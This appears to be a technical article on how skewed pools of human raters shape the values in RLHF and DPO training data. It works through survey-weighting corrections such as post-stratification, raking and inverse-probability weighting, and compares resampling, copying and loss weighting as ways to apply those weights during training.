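# Reweighting and synthetic data as ways to correct whose values a training corpus represents

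## How a training corpus comes to represent some people's values more than others'

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up values from people at two points. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the model tends to absorb the outlook that prevails in that text. For example, the Oxford Internet Institute notes that a model asked to help plan a wedding is more likely to describe a stereotypical Western one, with a white dress and roses. Developers then adjust the model using a far smaller set of human judgements about which answers are good, so a few dozen or a few thousand people decide what counts as a good answer for everyone who later uses the model.

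Researchers call the people who supply these judgements raters, and all the raters behind one dataset its rater pool. The target population is the group whose values the developer wants the data to represent, such as the adults of one country or everyone who uses the product. Choosing that population is hard, but the rater pool seldom matches any of the obvious candidates. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes rater pools as often being convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for choices such as how many raters to hire and whether they should mirror the public.

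### From a judgement to a trained model

A rater usually reads a prompt and two responses to it, then marks the better response. The prompt, the two responses and the mark together make a preference pair. Suppose the prompt comes from someone who has just won a promotion and whose ageing mother wants them to move back home. One response stresses duty to family and the other stresses the career. Both may be fluent and accurate, so the choice between them mostly depends on the rater's values.

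To learn from such pairs, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people's preferences turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical value $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in value:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

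Equal values of $r$ give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula normally uses a single $r$ for everybody, which does little harm as long as raters agree.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this assumption in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that estimates $r$, by adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made look as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying from its starting point, the reference model. In symbols, they maximise

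$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how the reward model can learn a shift in the labels if raters' working conditions push them in a consistent direction. The second step then optimises for that shift and may amplify it. Having raters work independently does not prevent this. Any consistent bias in the rater pool can have the same effect, including one that comes from who is in the pool.

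Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, using a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best model is

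$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z$ term, which would be very hard to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other:

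$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each pair, the loss compares how much likelier the preferred response has become since training began with how much likelier the rejected response has become. The loss falls as the gap widens in favor of the preferred response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning, because the preferences train the language model directly.

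Neither method, in this standard form, has a term for who the rater was. Both average over preference pairs, so a group's influence depends on how many pairs it supplied. In the promotion example, a pool of 100 raters who each judge once might contain 80 people from group A, 90% of whom prefer the career response, and 20 from group B, 10% of whom prefer it. The career response then wins 74 votes, and the best-fitting reward difference is $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05 in its favour. If the pool had 50 raters from each group and the preference rates stayed the same, the vote would split evenly and the difference would be zero.

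### Demographic skew and viewpoint skew

In that example the groups' opinions were known and only their sizes were wrong. Real pools can be skewed in two ways. Demographic skew is an imbalance in who is in the data, such as too many young people or too few people from Asia. Viewpoint skew is an imbalance in which opinions are in it. The two often occur together, but a pool can have either one alone, so correcting the demographics may not correct the opinions.

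Suppose half the target population is under 50, and 40% of the younger half and 80% of the older half would prefer the family-duty response. A developer recruits 80 younger and 20 older raters online. Suppose also that people who sign up for online rating work are less traditional than others their age.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Overall share preferring the family response |
|---|---|---|---|
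| Target population | 40% of one half | 80% of the other half | 60% |
| Pool as recruited | 20% of 80 raters | 50% of 20 raters | 26% |
| Pool with the ages balanced | 20% of one half | 50% of the other half | 35% |

Balancing the ages removes the demographic skew but moves the result only from 26% to 35%, when the true figure is 60%. If the raters had thought like other people their age, the recruited pool would have shown 48%, and balancing would have brought it to 60%. Balancing therefore depends on the recruited members of each group resembling those who were not recruited, which can't be determined from the raters' ages. Demographic skew can also exist without viewpoint skew, as when a pool is nine-tenths male but men and women agree on the question.

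### PRISM, a dataset that records who the raters were

Detecting even demographic skew requires records of the raters' backgrounds, and Sana and colleagues point out that public preference datasets rarely include them in any detail. The main exception is PRISM, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through the online work platform Prolific in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

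The 1,500 PRISM participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they thought an AI should behave, and 1,396 of them went on to talk with language models. Each was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that touched their values, and two about something people around them disagree over. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening prompt. The participant scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to score at each turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, because they wanted to capture disagreement. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies, each linked to a profile of the person who scored it. Sana and colleagues, who train on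 PRISM, convert the scores into preference pairs by using every two replies in a turn whose scores differ, so scores of 80, 60, 60 and 30 yield five pairs.

The researchers tried to recruit widely. In the US and the UK, they drew samples of at least 300 people, matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran a separate study for each country, balanced the genders where they could, and capped the number of places so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. But they could recruit only from Prolific's workers. About 100,600 of these met the requirements of fluent English and residence in their country of birth. Seven in ten of the eligible workers were in the US or the UK, and all those in Africa were in South Africa.

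*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM's participants as over 65% white, with over 40% from the US and the UK. In PRISM's own tables, 64.6% of participants are white, or 68.5% of those who stated an ethnicity. The tables also show that 42% were born in the US or the UK and 48.4% live in one of them. Half the participants are under 35 and 7% are 65 or over. About 58% hold a university degree. Nine were born in India and four in China, although those two countries have more than a third of the world's people. Thirty-one participants described themselves as Muslim. Almost all of the text is in English.

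Earlier pools of raters were narrower still. Kirk and colleagues compared theirs with five from early RLHF research and found that two consisted entirely of US residents and one entirely of UK residents. In one of the American pools, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Newer datasets such as Community Alignment, with 3,500 raters in five countries, are larger than Kirk and colleagues' but cover fewer countries.

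These figures all describe demographics, and PRISM gives only hints about viewpoints. Half of its participants call themselves non-religious, far above the worldwide share, and matching a sample on age, ethnicity and gender does not directly correct that. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the participants are active internet users who chose this task for hourly pay, much like the hypothetical raters in the table above.

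### Evidence that the choice of raters changes the model

A skewed pool of raters matters mainly if different raters lead to different models. Kirk and colleagues first tested this for the simpler decision of which finished model to adopt. They drew many random juries from the US and UK samples, let each jury pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that choice suited other people. Small juries tended to choose worse, and juries from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the US sample, juries of 100 white people did slightly better for the sample as a whole than representative juries of the same size, but worse for its non-white members, a loss the overall average did not show. No model was close to a consensus choice. The most popular had a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it beside three others.

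The most direct evidence about training comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany and showed each person five responses to gender-related prompts, written by a model without safety filters. Participants rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. People who saw the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

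Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, in a regression that also accounts for age, country, politics and ethnicity. The paper reports this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. The largest gap by ethnicity was on sensitivity, where Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating were 1.58 times those of white participants. On helpfulness, the odds of a higher rating from people aged 51 to 60 were 0.59 times those of the youngest group.

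Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, repeated this with seven base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio in the human ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 0.82 | Women's model 0.035 lower |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | Liberals' model 0.049 higher |
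| Black against white raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | White raters' model 0.046 higher |

All three differences between models are statistically significant, so the choice of raters does affect the trained model. But the differences are small, at 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seemingly technical decision to keep every rating, instead of taking a majority vote on each response, mattered more and lowered toxicity by a further 0.084. Raters also often disagreed with others in their own group. Agreement on toxicity within each group ran from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the responses, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Since GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, a low score may mean only that a group's idea of emotional awareness differs from GPT-4o-mini's. The experiment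 shows that the models differ, but it is much weaker evidence that one group's feedback makes a better model.

A group of participants can be nearly balanced on gender and still be skewed politically. Ali and colleagues aimed for balance on both in their study. They came close on gender, with 50% women and 47% men, but 54% of participants placed themselves on the liberal side and 19% on the conservative side.

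*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study for blind conversations with several models. Participants preferred a model trained with DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings to the generic model it started from, and tailoring the model to each individual added little. Training on ratings evidently does move a model toward raters' tastes. It is less clear how far those tastes reflect values, because the fine-tuned models had also become wordier and more flattering, and the study did not compare them with a model trained on a different pool.

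### Two repairs

One way to correct the imbalance is to weight the data, much as pollsters adjust a survey. Every rater's judgements stay in, but those from under-represented groups count for more in training and those from over-represented groups for less. Sana and colleagues, for example, weight each PRISM rater by their chance of being drawn for a panel that matches the US population.

Synthetic augmentation adds data that a language model has written on behalf of people missing from the corpus. The model may work from a description of an invented person or from a real person's survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues had language models turn the answers of 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries into roughly 500,000 preference pairs.

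## How survey weights are computed and what they assume

Pollsters rarely get a sample that matches the public, so they correct the one they have. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list the usual corrections and observe that machine-learning researchers typically make none. The same arithmetic applies to raters and their ratings as to respondents and their answers.

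### Post-stratification

Post-stratification sorts people into cells. A cell is a group that shares the same values of all the attributes used for weighting, such as women over 70 in one province. Everyone in cell $c$ gets the same weight:

$$w_c = \frac{P_c}{S_c}$$

Here $P_c$ is the cell's share of the target population and $S_c$ is its share of the pool. With $y_i$ for the answer of rater $i$, the weighted estimate is

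$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose 80% of a population belongs to group A and 20% to group B, but a pool of 1,000 raters has 980 from A and 20 from B. Suppose also that 70% of the A raters and 30% of the B raters approve of a response.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Raters | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 | |
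| Weighted raters | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Approval | 70% | 30% | 69.2% raw, 62% weighted |

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 people now carry a fifth of the result. If two more of them had approved, the raw estimate would rise by 0.2 points and the weighted one by 2. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

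$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{980 \times 0.816^2 + 20 \times 10^2} \approx 377$$

The 1,000 raters are therefore about as informative as 377 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to simulated raters who label tweets as offensive. In their example, two groups of equal size in the population make up two-thirds and one-third of the pool, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Only the ratio matters, so they multiply both by 4/3 and get 1 and 2. The population shares for such weights come from official statistics or surveys. The pool shares come from what raters report about their backgrounds, so a developer who never asked can't compute the weights.

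Post-stratification requires the population count for every cell, and the number of cells grows quickly. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, cross two sexes, six age groups and 17 Korean provinces, which makes 204 cells. With five-year age groups there are 544. A pool the size of PRISM, with 1,500 people, would average about seven raters per cell with 204 cells and fewer than three with 544.

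### Raking

Often a developer knows only the totals for each attribute. A statistics office may publish how many people are under 50 and how many hold a degree, but not how many people under 50 hold a degree. Raking, which needs only these totals, adjusts the weights to match the totals for one attribute, then the next, and repeats until all the totals match.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 80 are under 50 and 56 hold a degree. In the population, 50% are under 50 and 40% hold a degree.

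| | Raters | Match age | Match education | Match age again | Settled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 48 | 30 | 24 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 0.52 |
| Under 50, no degree | 32 | 20 | 24 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 0.79 |
| 50 and over, degree | 8 | 20 | 16 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 1.90 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 12 | 30 | 36 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 2.90 |
| *Total under 50 (target 50)* | 80 | 50 | 48 | 50.0 | 50.0 | |
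| *Total with degree (target 40)* | 56 | 50 | 40 | 40.4 | 40.0 | |

To match the age target, the developer multiplies both younger cells by 50/80 and both older cells by 50/20. Half of the weighted raters now hold a degree, but the target is 40%, so the developer multiplies the degree cells by 40/50 and the others by 60/50. This moves the under-50 total from 50 to 48, so the developer adjusts for age again. The corrections shrink each time, and after a few more rounds both totals match their targets. Each cell's weight is its final weighted count divided by its original number of raters.

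Raking corrects the totals for each attribute but keeps the pool's association between attributes. Among these 100 raters, the odds of holding a degree are 2.25 times as high for the young as for the old, and raking leaves that ratio unchanged at every step. If the true ratio is different, the weighted shares of combinations such as young people with degrees will be wrong even though every total is right. Song and Hong found small mismatches of this kind after raking a million invented Korean personas.

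### Modelling who takes part, or what people would answer

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the chance that a person ended up in the pool. Someone who had a 1 in 10,000 chance stands for 10,000 people. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the weight for a person with attributes $x$ as

$$w(x) = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}$$

where $s=1$ means that the person is in the pool. If the population in the 980/20 example has a million people, the overall chance of being in the pool is 0.001. The 980 A raters come from 800,000 people, a chance of 0.001225, and the 20 B raters come from 200,000, a chance of 0.0001. The weights are again 0.82 and 10.

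The method is useful when there are too many attributes to sort people into cells, or when the attributes are too detailed, such as exact age or hours spent online. The developer then estimates each person's chance of being in the pool with a model, usually a logistic regression that compares the pool with a reference sample of the population. This requires individual records from a good survey that asked about the same attributes, since published totals aren't enough.

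If a survey designer sets everyone's chance of selection in advance, the weights are exact. When people volunteer online, their chances are unknown and a model has to estimate them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that weighting by estimated chances is extremely sensitive to errors, because a small estimated chance produces a very large weight. If the model put a B rater's chance at 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the weight would be 50 instead of 10.

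Multilevel regression with post-stratification models the answers instead. A regression first estimates the approval rate $p_c$ in every cell from the cell's attributes, for example

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_c) = \beta_0 + a_{\text{age}(c)} + b_{\text{education}(c)} + e_c$$

The terms $a$, $b$ and $e$ are adjustments for the age group, the education level and the particular cell. The model assumes that each set of adjustments follows a normal distribution around zero, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the values predicted from the rest of the data. Suppose the other terms predict 30% approval in a cell, and this prediction is about as informative as ten raters. Two raters in that cell who both disapprove then lower the estimate only to about 25%. The last step is ordinary post-stratification, $\hat{y} = \sum_c P_c\, \hat{p}_c$, so the developer needs the population's full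 cell counts.

This method works far better than dividing one share by another when cells contain few people. But it estimates the answer to one question at a time and doesn't produce a weight that a developer can attach to a rater and reuse across a whole dataset.

### Two assumptions

All four methods assume that, within a cell, people in the pool resemble people outside it. Kimura and Hino write this as $P(s=1 \mid x, y) = P(s=1 \mid x)$. Among people with the same attributes $x$, the probability of taking part ($s=1$) does not depend on their answer $y$.

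When the assumption fails, weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose that 80% of the B people outside the pool approve of the response, compared with 30% of the 20 B people in it. The true population figure is then 72%. The raw estimate of 69.2% is off by about 3 points, while the weighted estimate of 62% is off by 10. The weighted estimate is worse because it gives more influence to 20 people who are not typical of B, which no one could tell from the ratings.

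Weighting also needs at least one person in every cell, because an empty cell has no answers to weight. Empty cells are common even when recruitment isn't skewed. A random pool of 1,000 people has about a 13% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 0.2% of the population. PRISM has four participants who were born in China. If a developer split them by two genders and six age groups, at least eight of the twelve cells would be empty.

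All the ways of handling an empty cell use data from other people. A developer can merge it with a neighbouring cell, whose members then represent both groups. Raking leaves the cell at zero and makes up the totals from cells that share one of its attributes. Multilevel regression fills the cell with a prediction based on data from other cells. None of these methods will recover the missing people's views if those views are distinctive.

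### Why size does not cure selection

It is tempting to think that a large enough pool would make all of this unnecessary. Meng showed exactly why it doesn't. Take any sample of $n$ people from a population of $N$, and let $f = n/N$ be the fraction sampled. The error of the sample mean is

$$\bar{y}_n - \bar{y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The first term, $\rho$, is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Meng calls this the data defect correlation. The middle term falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The last term, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, so the error is larger when people's answers vary more.

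To derive the identity, let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample mean is the population average of $R \times y$ divided by $f$, the population average of $R$. Subtracting the population mean leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(R,y)/f$. Since $R$ has variance $f(1-f)$, the covariance equals $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives the identity. No step depends on how people entered the sample, so the identity holds for both random and non-random samples, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) also notes.

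In the 980/20 example, with a population of a million, the raw error is 7.2 points. Putting that into the identity gives a correlation of 0.0047, which most researchers would dismiss as nothing. But random selection would typically keep it near $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.001. Meng also defines an effective sample size that counts bias as well as lost precision, approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

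By this measure, the 1,000 unweighted raters are worth about 45 people chosen at random.

If the pool and the population were both a hundred times larger, with 100,000 raters from a population of 100 million and the same mix of groups, the error would still be 7.2 points. The pool would still be only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 45 people. But the usual margin of error would shrink from about 3 points to 0.3. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

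Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large national survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the pollster. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng needed the election result to work this out, because a survey only includes people who took part and so can't show how they differ from those who didn't. Developers who collect judgements about values usually have no such result to check against.

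A sample matched on demographics can still be biased. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to the 2024 election, using a survey of 60,000 people chosen to match US adults on attributes such as gender and race. The survey still had too few Trump voters. For estimating Trump's share of the vote, each state's sample was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 people. The largest, with 4,222 respondents in Texas, was equivalent to 19 random ones, and the smallest, with 85 in Vermont, to 12. These figures include people who did not vote, but limiting the sample to confirmed voters reduced the typical error only from 13 points to 12. Chooi could cut it to 5 points by assuming the same average correlation as in 2016, but this correction works only if the bias has been measured before and has stayed about the same.

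*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against official counts and found that weighting also failed to correct their estimates. One, a survey of Facebook users, collected about 250,000 responses a week. Even after weighting, it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021, and its April estimate was less accurate than a random sample of ten people would be expected to give. The weights covered age and gender but not education or race. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of the weighted sample.

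Weighting by the missing attributes does not guarantee an accurate estimate. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people did weight by education and race and was still 14 points too high. The most accurate of the three surveys had only about 1,000 respondents and was about 4 points off. Its organisers recruited by postal address and gave internet access to people who had none. This careful recruitment improved accuracy more than a huge sample or a fuller set of weights did.

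### Trimming extreme weights

Meng's identity has a version for weighted data:

$$\text{error} = \rho_w \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f+\mathrm{CV}^2}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation that remains after weighting, and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Good weights bring $\rho_w$ closer to zero, but uneven weights enlarge the middle term. If the weights in the 980/20 example left the correlation unchanged, they would increase the error by 63%.

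Pollsters therefore often trim the weights, which means capping the largest ones. Trimming gives up some of the correction, which adds bias, but it also reduces the estimate's variance. Whether this lowers the overall error depends on the size of the pool. The table below assumes that the raters in each group resemble the rest of their group. "Typical error" is the square root of the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error. The smaller pool has 98 A raters and 2 B raters.

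| Weight of a B rater | Expected estimate | Effective sample size (Kish, 1,000 raters) | Typical error, 1,000 raters | Typical error, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an A rater | 69.2% | 1,000 | 7.3 points | 8.5 points |
| Capped at 5 | 65.6% | 702 | 4.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Full weight of 10 | 62.0% | 377 | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |

With 1,000 raters, the cap is a mistake because it adds 3.6 points of bias while reducing random error by less than a point. With 100 raters, the cap helps, because under the full weight two people would account for a fifth of the result.

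Trimming rules are usually fixed in advance. According to Song and Hong, Korean standards for election polls allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region, which would rule out a pool that needed a weight of 10. Kimura and Hino describe a smoother alternative from machine learning, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one-half would reduce the B weight from 10 to about 3.2. Either rule reduces the influence of the people most underrepresented in the pool.

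### How much demographics explain

Demographic weights can correct only the part of the error that demographics explain. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. The benefit of weighting depended on how well the attributes predicted the answers.

Demographic traits and political views predict rather little about people's answers to many questions about values. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used age, gender, education, income and position on a left-right scale to predict people's answers within countries. The 42 questions came from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries and subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, which corresponds to about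 4% of the variation. The highest was 0.47, or 22%, for a question on how people feel about their household income. Wang used linear regressions, so a more flexible model might do somewhat better. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report that political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks in the United States.

Weighting can help more than these percentages suggest. In the 980/20 example, the two groups' approval rates are 40 points apart, yet group membership explains only 11% of the variation in the population, because people also disagree within each group. Correcting the group sizes still moved the estimate by 7 points. But taking part can also be correlated with the part of people's answers that demographics don't explain. At Wang's median of 0.21, if taking part is equally correlated with the explained and unexplained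 parts, the unexplained part produces an error nearly five times as large as the explained part does, and weighting by those attributes would not remove it.

The evidence is more mixed for ratings of text. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites work by Pei and Jurgens, who found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness differed systematically by the rater's age, gender, race and education. It also cites Deng and colleagues, who analyzed eight datasets and found that such attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found a detectable but small association between raters' demographics and their labels for election-related posts, roughly 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 34 workers supplied those labels, so these associations may partly reflect the habits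 of a few individuals.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tried to separate individual habits from group differences in ratings of harmful language. Once their model accounted for how severe each rater is in general, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own in either of the two datasets they analysed in full. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so this doesn't prove that demographics are irrelevant. Some effects appeared only for certain texts. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. A pool with too few older raters could therefore produce misleading ratings for texts that contain slurs, even if it made little difference for most other texts.

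The choice of attributes matters too. *DVMap* (2026) finds that, in the World Values Survey, religion, income or occupation can predict some values considerably better than country does. Adding such attributes to the weights would help, but it soon produces empty cells. Splitting Song and Hong's 204 cells by four religious groups and five income bands would create 4,080 cells, and a pool of 1,500 raters would leave at least 2,580 of them empty.

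## Applying weights when a model is trained

A pollster can apply weights by taking a weighted average, but a developer has to build them into training, and there are three common ways to do that. In the pool of 980 raters from group A and 20 from group B, the weights are 0.82 for A and 10 for B. If each rater judged once, the developer can copy the B judgements until they make up a fifth of the dataset. The developer can also leave the dataset unchanged and have the training program draw from B a fifth of the time. In the third method, the program draws evenly from the whole pool but multiplies the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by 10 for each B judgement and by 0.82 for each A judgement.

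### Copying, sampling and loss weighting

Over the whole dataset, the three methods come to the same thing. Doubling the loss on one example adds exactly as much as including the example twice. With $\bar\ell_c$ for the average loss on judgements from group $c$, and $P_c$ and $S_c$ for the group's shares of the population and the pool,

$$\sum_c S_c \times \frac{P_c}{S_c}\, \bar\ell_c = \sum_c P_c\, \bar\ell_c$$

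The left side is loss weighting, and the right side is sampling at the population's shares. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that the two are equivalent when every training step uses all the data.

Real training steps use a small random batch instead, and here the methods part ways.

| | Copying | Sampling | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Each B judgement appears 12 times | Each draw has a 20% chance of coming from B | A B judgement's loss counts 10 times, an A judgement's 0.82 times |
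| B's share of the total loss weight | 19.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Batches of 32 with no B judgement | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 52% |

With loss weighting, half the batches contain no judgements from B, and most of the rest contain a single one, which counts ten times. The updates to the model are therefore right on average but vary widely from batch to batch.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, give the exact difference for two groups whose members all share one loss function. Let $g_c$ be the push that a judgement from group $c$ gives to one of the model's parameters, and let $\bar g = \sum_c P_c\, g_c$ be the average push. For a single random judgement, the variance of the push is

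$$\text{sampling: } \sum_c P_c\, g_c^2 - \bar g^2 \qquad\qquad \text{loss weighting: } \sum_c \frac{P_c^2}{S_c}\, g_c^2 - \bar g^2$$

If each A judgement pushes the parameter up by 1 and each B judgement pushes it down by 1, the average push is 0.6 under both methods. The variance is 0.64 with sampling and 2.29 with loss weighting. The first term of the second formula is 2.65, which equals 1,000 divided by the pool's effective sample size of 377. Uneven weights reduce precision in training for the same reason they do in a poll.

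An and colleagues also built a toy problem in which the extra variance leads training to the worse answer. The model has one parameter, which can settle at 1 or −1, and 1 is better for the population overall. The group that favours 1 makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, so its weight is 6. Near 1, only this group's examples move the parameter. At the learning rate of 0.5, an unweighted example moves the parameter halfway back to 1. Multiplying the loss by 6 makes the step six times as long, so the parameter overshoots and lands twice as far from 1 on the other side. Starting from 1.1, it goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2, then settles at −1. With sampling, the group's examples come up six times as often, but each one only halves the distance to 1, so the parameter stays near 1. A learning rate below about 0.33 would fix this example, but An and colleagues constructed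 another in which the parameter still drifts to the worse answer under loss weighting at a learning rate of 0.12.

Outside toy problems the damage is usually milder. Li and colleagues trained translation models on a large language pair and a small one together, for instance English to Czech with 56 million sentence pairs and English to Romanian with 600,000. The size of the gradient varied more between batches with loss weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with sampling (0.62). Models learned faster with sampling, though with enough training both methods reached the same loss on held-out text. But when the researchers sampled the small pair very heavily alongside English to French, the model began to overfit the Romanian examples, getting worse on new sentences, before it had finished learning French. The judgements of only 20 raters would be even easier for a model to memorise than those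 Romanian examples.

Copying examples works much like sampling them, except that copying makes the dataset longer and is limited to whole numbers, while sampling can use any fraction. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) treats copying and loss weighting as two ways to minimise the same objective, and finds that copying can give much less variable updates than loss weighting.

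Developers still use loss weighting mainly because it is convenient. According to *DomainPilot* (2026), changing the sampling from batch to batch can break the sequential reading that fast data pipelines rely on and leave processors idle, whereas loss weighting does not affect the pipeline. This hardly matters for a preference dataset of a few tens of thousands of pairs, where sampling seems the better default if some weights are large, provided the developer watches for overfitting. With weights between, say, 0.5 and 2, any of the three methods should work.

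### PAIR, which copies judgements

Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), the method that Eckman and colleagues propose, uses copying. The developer computes post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a constant $K$ and rounds. The number of extra copies of a judgement with weight $w_i$ is

$$n_i = \operatorname{round}(K w_i) - 1$$

The constant matters because the weights are rounded. In the 980/20 pool, weights of 0.82 and 10 round to 1 and 10, which gives B only 16.9% of the data. If the weights are first scaled to 1 and 12.25, each B judgement appears 12 times and B gets 19.7% of the data. To reach exactly 20%, a developer would have to include each A judgement 4 times and each B judgement 49 times, which makes the dataset almost five times as long.

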